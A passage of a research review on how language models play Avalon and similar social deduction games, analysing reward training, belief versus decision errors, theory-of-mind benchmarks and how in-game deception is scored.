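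Zhang and colleagues then combined the two. One model controlled every player on a side and earned rewards for identifying roles and influencing decisions, plus smaller rewards for events such as the choice of a favourable team. It lost reward for badly formatted answers and for revealing hidden information. The model earned no reward for winning, but the win rate still rose from near zero to between 0.65 and 0.75, and the role-identification score reached 0.85 to 0.90.

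The reward covered events close to winning as well as beliefs, so better beliefs may not explain all the wins. The trained players were also copies of one model and could learn to vote as a bloc, as GRAIL players did, so an influence score near 1.0 may partly reflect copies following one another. Training with only the belief rewards and then counting wins would show how much improved beliefs contribute to winning.

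### An Assassin that learned to say little

In a further set of runs, Zhang and colleagues went back to rewarding only wins but kept the trained player in one role throughout each run. The Assassin improved clearly and steadily, while results for Merlin, the Servant and the Minion stayed noisy. The Assassin's replies also became much shorter. It often agreed briefly during discussions and votes, and seemed to focus mainly on naming Merlin.

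Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Assassin's unusual position. If good completes three quests, the Assassin wins or loses on a single guess, so his reward shows almost directly whether he identified Merlin. A Servant's result depends on teams, votes and arguments that involve four other players. If this explanation is right, the training improved the Assassin's beliefs about who Merlin is, even though it did not reward beliefs directly.

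The contrast with the Minion, who has the same knowledge but makes no final guess, supports the researchers' interpretation. But they report the Assassin's reward and the length of his replies, not how often he identified Merlin. An Assassin who agrees with everyone might also get onto more quests and win by sabotaging them. Separate counts of wins by sabotage and wins by identifying Merlin would show which increased.

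Even if the Assassin did find Merlin more often, he may have learned the habits of particular opponents. The other players were fixed models, so any quirk in how they played Merlin would recur across games. Suppose that Merlin is the first good player to object to a team in 60% of games. An Assassin who always names that player would be right nearly twice as often as chance, without working out what anyone knows. The same rule would almost always fail against a Merlin who waits for others to object. Short replies fit this explanation just as well, because an agent that relies on a quirk has little to discuss.

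Zhang and colleagues did test a trained model against unfamiliar opponents, but in nine-player Werewolf. Playing the good side, the model won between 72% and 96% of its games against each of nine other models, with 100 games per opponent. It controlled the whole side and had learned from rewards for beliefs and influence. The result shows that this kind of training can carry over to new opponents, but it is not evidence about an Assassin trained on wins alone. Zhang and colleagues also list exploiting particular models as one way their agents might influence others.

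The paper doesn't name the base model or the opponents in the fixed-role runs, so it is hard to guess what quirks the trained model could have learned to exploit. One test in Avalon would be to give the trained Assassin and its untrained base model the same finished discussions, some from unfamiliar models and some from people, and compare how often each correctly identifies Merlin.

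## Belief errors and decision errors

Having the trained Assassin judge finished discussions would test only its beliefs, since it would have no quests or votes to handle. Most Avalon results come from whole games, where a player can lose through a belief error, meaning wrong beliefs about roles, or a decision error, meaning a bad choice given what the player believes. Researchers disagree about which explains most of language models' bad play, partly because they rarely define the two precisely enough to measure.

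### Splitting a loss in two

Let V(b, p) be the share of games a player wins when decision rule p acts on beliefs b. The rule turns beliefs into proposals, votes, quest cards and remarks. To find out where a model loses games, compare its beliefs and rule, bₘ and pₘ, with those of a reference player, bᵣ and pᵣ, in the same seat against the same opponents:

V(bᵣ, pᵣ) − V(bₘ, pₘ) = [V(bᵣ, pᵣ) − V(bₘ, pᵣ)] + [V(bₘ, pᵣ) − V(bₘ, pₘ)].

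The first bracket is the belief error, the wins lost when the reference player's rule is applied to the model's beliefs. The second is the decision error, the further wins lost when the model's own rule replaces the reference player's.

A model's beliefs should be compared with what a careful player could have worked out from the same evidence. Comparing them with the true roles would count bad luck as a belief error. For example, a Servant who suspects A after A and B's quest produced a fail card has made no error, even if A turns out to be good.

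The size of each error also depends on the order in which the experimenter replaces the parts. Here are some invented win rates:

| | Reference rule | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reference beliefs | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Model's beliefs | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The model loses 0.35 in total. Replacing the beliefs first, as in the formula, gives a belief error of 0.20 and a decision error of 0.15. Replacing the rule first gives a belief error of 0.10 and a decision error of 0.25. Both calculations are correct, but which error is larger depends on the order of replacement.

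The two orders give different answers because good beliefs help a player more when it uses them well. A player who votes for anyone who asks, for example, gains little from knowing who is evil. Averaging the two orders would give 0.15 for beliefs and 0.20 for decisions, but it would hide this dependence, so it is better to report all four win rates. An 80% chance of detecting the 0.10 difference between the two answers would require roughly 700 games in each of the four conditions.

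A player can also make a decision error with sound beliefs. In the earlier example, A and B's quest produced one fail card, and evil players play a fail card 70% of the time. The Servant correctly believes that A and B are each 57% likely to be evil, and C and D 43%. If she now has to pick two companions, she makes a decision error by choosing C and D because each is less likely to be evil. That team is all good only if A and B are the evil pair, which has a probability of 13%. If she takes A and C instead, the team is all good if B and D are the evil pair, which has a probability of 22%. The mistake only lowers the quest's chance of success from 41% to 39%, because evil players sometimes play success.

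This is a decision error if the Servant knew the probability of each pair and ignored it, but not if she kept only one number per player, because then she lacked the belief she needed. Wrong beliefs can also be harmless. A Servant who puts A at 0.90 instead of 0.57 may still choose the best team, so a poor deduction score doesn't always mean a large belief error in the sense defined here.

### Why concealment resists the split

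Merlin and the evil players know everyone's side from the start, so they should make no belief errors about sides. Their losses can still come from belief errors as well as decision errors, because they choose what to say based on what they think other players believe, and they can be wrong about that.

In the earlier example of Merlin's accusation, naming the right two players raised the Assassin's belief that he was Merlin to 0.75 and cut good's chance of winning from 33% to 20%. If Merlin had expected the Assassin's belief to rise only to 0.40, he would have expected to win 0.8 × 0.6, or 48% of the time, and accusing them would have been a sensible choice based on a false belief. A Merlin who foresaw the 0.75 and accused them anyway would have made a decision error, although his words and his chance of winning would have been the same.

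Adding beliefs about beliefs to b doesn't solve the problem, because the same ability can still count as either belief or decision. If b includes an accurate prediction of how each listener would react to each possible remark, Merlin only has to pick the best remark, and nearly all of his skill counts as belief. If b includes only what the listeners believe now, predicting their reactions becomes part of the decision rule. Rahimirad and colleagues say a player needs second-order beliefs to be Merlin, but they avoid the problem by leaving those beliefs to future work.

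Reading transcripts doesn't resolve this either. In a sample discussion from AvalonBench, the Assassin proposes a team of himself and two good players, and Merlin replies that the proposal "seems reasonable". Light and colleagues interpret this as skilled play: Merlin agrees in order to hide his role, and says "seems" to hint at a concern. But both Servants, who didn't know the other players' roles, had just said that the proposal "seems like a solid team composition", so Merlin may simply have been copying them.

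In another sample, an Assassin recommends Player 1 for his dedication to "the cause of Evil". Player 1 is a Servant, and the Assassin's prompt had listed the evil players. The remark expresses a false belief about Player 1's side, and saying it aloud exposes the Assassin. Even if both remarks had appeared in the same game, a win rate would not show how much each mistake affected the outcome.

Asking a model privately what others believe can help separate belief errors from decision errors. In Zhang's scenes about hidden facts, for example, most open-weight models correctly identified that their character couldn't understand the secret but revealed it anyway. This suggests that at least some concealment failures happen even when the model has a correct belief about what the character knows.

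### The case for poor decisions

Light and colleagues argue that models can infer roles but cannot use what they infer. Their argument has three premises:

1. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 named players' sides slightly more accurately than the Servant bot did.
2. GPT-3.5 won fewer games than the bot from the same seat.
3. A player who knows at least as much as another but wins less often must be making worse decisions.

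The paper does not hold this position throughout. Its conclusion states that models can deduce identities from discussion, but its list of contributions includes deduction among the abilities that models lack. For games without discussion, the paper instead suggests that the models have trouble understanding the rules and forming even simple strategies.

The first two premises rest on small samples, but the third would be doubtful even with thousands of games. A deduction score is an average, but winning depends on having the right belief in time. A Servant who identifies both evil players only after the second failed quest may score well and still have too few quests left to win. The score also counts each player separately, though a leader needs to identify a whole team of good players.

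A direct question may also create the belief it is meant to measure. GPT-3.5 might work out that Player 2 is evil when asked about Player 2, but never consider whether Player 2 is evil when asked to vote. The model would then be failing to make the inference when it votes, rather than failing to act on it. A designer could fix this by having the model judge every player before each vote, much as ReCon does before each speech.

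Light and colleagues could reply that some players have nothing to infer and still play badly. In the discussion where Merlin agreed with the Assassin, the Minion told everyone that the proposal was "a good choice for Evil". The Minion already knew every player's side, so better role inference would not have helped. This is good evidence that models make errors that don't come from wrong beliefs about roles, although the model was GPT-3.5 and the prompt had told evil players not to pretend to be other roles. It doesn't show how many of the Servant's losses have the same cause, because a Servant starts without knowing the other players' sides.

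### The case for poor inference

Rahimirad and colleagues put the failure earlier, in the inference itself. Their case can be stated as follows:

1. Finding the evil players means combining a fixed number of evil roles with uncertain evidence from many rounds.
2. Language models do this badly. The smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed the simple puzzle about Eve, and larger models struggle as games get longer.
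3. When a factor graph supplies the beliefs and a fixed rule makes the choices, a model's side wins many more games.

They conclude that a program outside the language model should track beliefs. The third premise matters most here, because their tests come close to measuring the split defined above. Take the graph's beliefs without the chat as the reference beliefs, and GRAIL's rule for teams and votes as the reference rule. Each version played 40 games, and the last two columns are calculated from the wins:

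| Llama 3.1 model | Wins with graph's beliefs and fixed rule | Wins with model's beliefs and fixed rule | Wins with model's beliefs and choices | Belief error | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405B | 24 | 17 | 4 | 7 games | 13 games |
| 70B | 24 | 7 | 14 | 17 games | −7 games |
| 8B | 25 or 30 | 1 | 0 | 24 or 29 games | 1 game |

The 8B row has two values because Rahimirad and colleagues' chart shows 25 wins with the graph's beliefs, while their text reports 75%, which is 30 wins. With either value, the two smaller models lost mainly because of their beliefs, and the largest lost more because of its decisions. The 70B model's figure is negative because it won more games when it made its own choices. That difference could be due to chance, as could the seven games attributed to the 405B model's beliefs. No version has the model act on the graph's beliefs, so the calculation can't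 be repeated in the other order.

The strongest reason to doubt the large belief errors is how GRAIL converts a model's judgment into a vote. A judgment of "same" sets a player's probability of being evil to 0.5, and the rule approves only teams whose members are all below 0.5. Read literally, the rule would reject any team that includes a player judged "same", except for the first team of the game. Four cautious good players could reject five teams in a row and lose without believing anything false. The 8B model may have won only once as much because of this rule as because of bad inference. The vote counts from those games would show whether this is the case.

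The second premise is also too broad. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 solved the puzzle about Eve and won almost as many games as GRAIL, so the puzzle shows a weakness in smaller models, not all language models. Rahimirad and colleagues can cite o4-mini's less accurate votes in the fifth round as evidence for the premise, but votes depend on decisions as well as beliefs.

Research outside Avalon supports their argument better. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) tests pairs of models in a dialogue game where both must independently settle on the same answer, known as a Schelling point. The test varies what each model knows about the other's knowledge, and only frontier models handled all the variations. The models' reasoning showed that most failures came from losing track of who knew what, such as treating private knowledge as shared. A Merlin who made this mistake might assume that the Servants already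 know whom to distrust.

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness when models extracted facts and beliefs from text, with every model less accurate about the characters' beliefs than about facts of the world. *Avalon-ToM-Bench* (2026) reportedly tested 28 models on four Avalon tasks and found a similar gap, with models doing better on the rules than on social reasoning.

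*Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025) comes closer to separating the two errors, because one version of its task provides the other person's preferences. OpenAI's o1-preview planned better than people in that version, but people did better by 11% when the preferences had to be discovered. This is consistent with the model planning well but having poor information about the other person.

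Even so, poor inference doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers suggest that people did better because they knew to ask about preferences, and asking is a decision. In Avalon, a leader can likewise learn about a doubtful pair by choosing to send them on a quest. A player who never does so may draw the right conclusions from the evidence and still know too little. An experimenter who replaces only that player's beliefs in the third round would count the effect of a bad choice in the first round as a belief error.

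### The case against the tests

A third explanation is that the tests produce much of the apparent weakness. No single paper makes this case in full, but Light and colleagues report much of the evidence for it. The argument is that a low score reveals a weakness only if a competent player in the same position would have scored higher, and that many Avalon tests make this hard to know.

The two sides may not be evenly matched, so a low win rate for a player on the good side is hard to interpret without a comparison from the same seat. A model can also appear good at inferring roles when evil players and Merlin reveal their own. Much of the evidence comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, which no longer represent what language models can do.

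AvalonBench also withheld the voting records from the models. An example shows how useful these records could be. Suppose the model is a Servant and the first proposed team is A and B. Players A, B and C vote for it, and D votes against. On the first quest, evil bots approve only teams with an evil player, the Merlin bot approves only teams without one, and a Servant bot approves only teams that include itself.

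C isn't on the team, so C can't be a Servant. If C were Merlin, A and B would both be good, and only D could be evil, but there must be two evil players. C is therefore evil, and the team must include an evil player. D voted against such a team, so D is good and the other evil player is A or B. The good player of those two approved a team with an evil member, so that player can't be Merlin. Merlin must therefore be D.

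One vote identified an evil player and Merlin with certainty, but a model would have to know the bots' rules to see this, and it could not learn them from a single game. A player who kept notes over several games might discover the rules, but AvalonBench gave the models neither the votes nor a memory of earlier games.

Flaws in the test alone can't explain why the models did worse than others under the same conditions. The Servant bot didn't use the voting records either, yet it won more often than GPT-3.5. People who read the same transcripts as GPT-4 were better at finding the evil players.

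This is a good objection to blaming the withheld votes, but the same conditions can still suit one player better than another, for example if the Servant bot's voting rule happens to work well with the other bots' rules. The comparison with human readers avoids this problem because nobody's votes affected the game, so it is better evidence of a real weakness in GPT-4. Newer models would have to be tested on the same transcripts to find out whether the weakness remains.

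The flaws also affect scores in different directions. Withholding votes probably lowers models' inference scores, while opponents who announce their roles raise them. Correcting the tests might therefore make models look better at deciding but worse at inferring roles.

### Predicting a player and adapting to one

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that many tests of it in language models measure the wrong thing. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) summarises their distinction as one between literal theory of mind, which means predicting others, and functional theory of mind, which means adapting to new partners.

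AvalonBench's scripted Minion always leaves the sabotage to the Assassin when they share a quest. If the Assassin tossed a coin to decide which card to play, the quest would fail only half the time. An Assassin who correctly predicts that the Minion will play success shows literal theory of mind. He shows functional theory of mind if he then always plays fail instead of tossing the coin.

If the Assassin keeps tossing the coin, his failure to adapt doesn't by itself show which kind of error he made. He may not have noticed the Minion's habit, which is a wrong belief about how his partner behaves, or he may have noticed it but not changed his own play, which is a decision error. The beliefs in V(b, p) would have to include how other players behave as well as which roles they have.

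In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues define functional theory of mind a little differently, as the ability to act optimally on beliefs that nobody asks about directly. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in a simulated household, where agents have private information and limited communication. This definition isn't restricted to play with new partners, so it would also apply to a Servant who has played with the same group for years but forgets her suspicions when she votes.

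A player can also make good decisions without accurate beliefs about the other players. In the fixed-role training described earlier, the Assassin may have learned a reliable response to one model's habits without being able to say what any player knew. He would then play well against familiar opponents but lack the functional theory of mind that Riemer and colleagues want tests to measure, because that requires adapting to new opponents.

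### Belief scores and results in other games

Two studies of other games show how beliefs, behaviour and results can diverge. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) uses a benchmark called MOSAIC, in which two agents move around a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knows which box contains money and has to guide the other to it or mislead them, using speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. The informed agent is prompted either to act on its own preferences or to consider what the other agent believes.

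This instruction did not reliably produce the expected change across 11 models that process both images and text. Most informed agents gave no clear signals with their movement or gaze. The largest InternVL model signalled clearly when it was supposed to help, but its partner, another copy of the model, didn't respond to the signals. PCM-LLM, a system with a hand-built component for reasoning about beliefs, succeeded in every condition. In its runs, agreement between the partner's choices and the informed agent's signals, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.90 when the informed agent competed without modelling its partner's beliefs and −0.44 when it tried to deceive.

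In MOSAIC, Yan and colleagues conclude that models have a gap between inferring beliefs and acting on them. But their main results don't include a separate score for the accuracy of the models' beliefs, so the failures could also come from wrong beliefs. They tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and they didn't test people. MOSAIC does show that telling a small model to consider another agent's beliefs may not change its behaviour.

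Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measures beliefs more directly. In AmongUs-X, a test based on the video game *Among Us*, players state how likely each of the others is to be an impostor before and after each discussion. Mirakhor scores detection with a version of the Brier score, and deception by how much the discussion lowers the crew's suspicion of the impostor:

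ΔSᵢ = average over crew members j of [bⱼ(i) before − bⱼ(i) after],

where bⱼ(i) is the probability that crew member j gives to player i being an impostor. If the crew's average suspicion falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the impostor scores 0.15. If it rises to 0.60, he scores −0.10.

Mirakhor compared these scores with ratings based on wins, using 21 models and more than 8,700 games. Crew members' ratings correlated strongly with their detection scores (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their deception scores (0.22), and more strongly with a measure of survival and progress towards their goal (0.47). An impostor can win without changing anyone's mind, by hiding until time runs out or by killing quickly.

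With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 between deception and winning is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one, so it doesn't prove that deception is irrelevant to winning. When each model played against copies of itself, every model's average deception score was negative, meaning that impostors were more suspected after discussion than before it.

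The design may account for some of this. The software offers each impostor three cover stories based on the state of the game, which makes part of the decision for them. It also checks players' claims about their locations against its records and can add "LIE DETECTED" to a listener's prompt. Mirakhor says these features are meant to keep memory errors and accidental confessions from dominating the results, but the warning could also make a false alibi much harder to sustain. A version without the warnings would show how much of the rise in suspicion comes from what the impostors say.

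In Avalon, an experimenter could ask the Assassin and the Servants the same questions before and after Merlin speaks. If Merlin also privately predicted their answers before speaking, the experimenter could tell whether he had misjudged his listeners or had foreseen the danger and spoken anyway.
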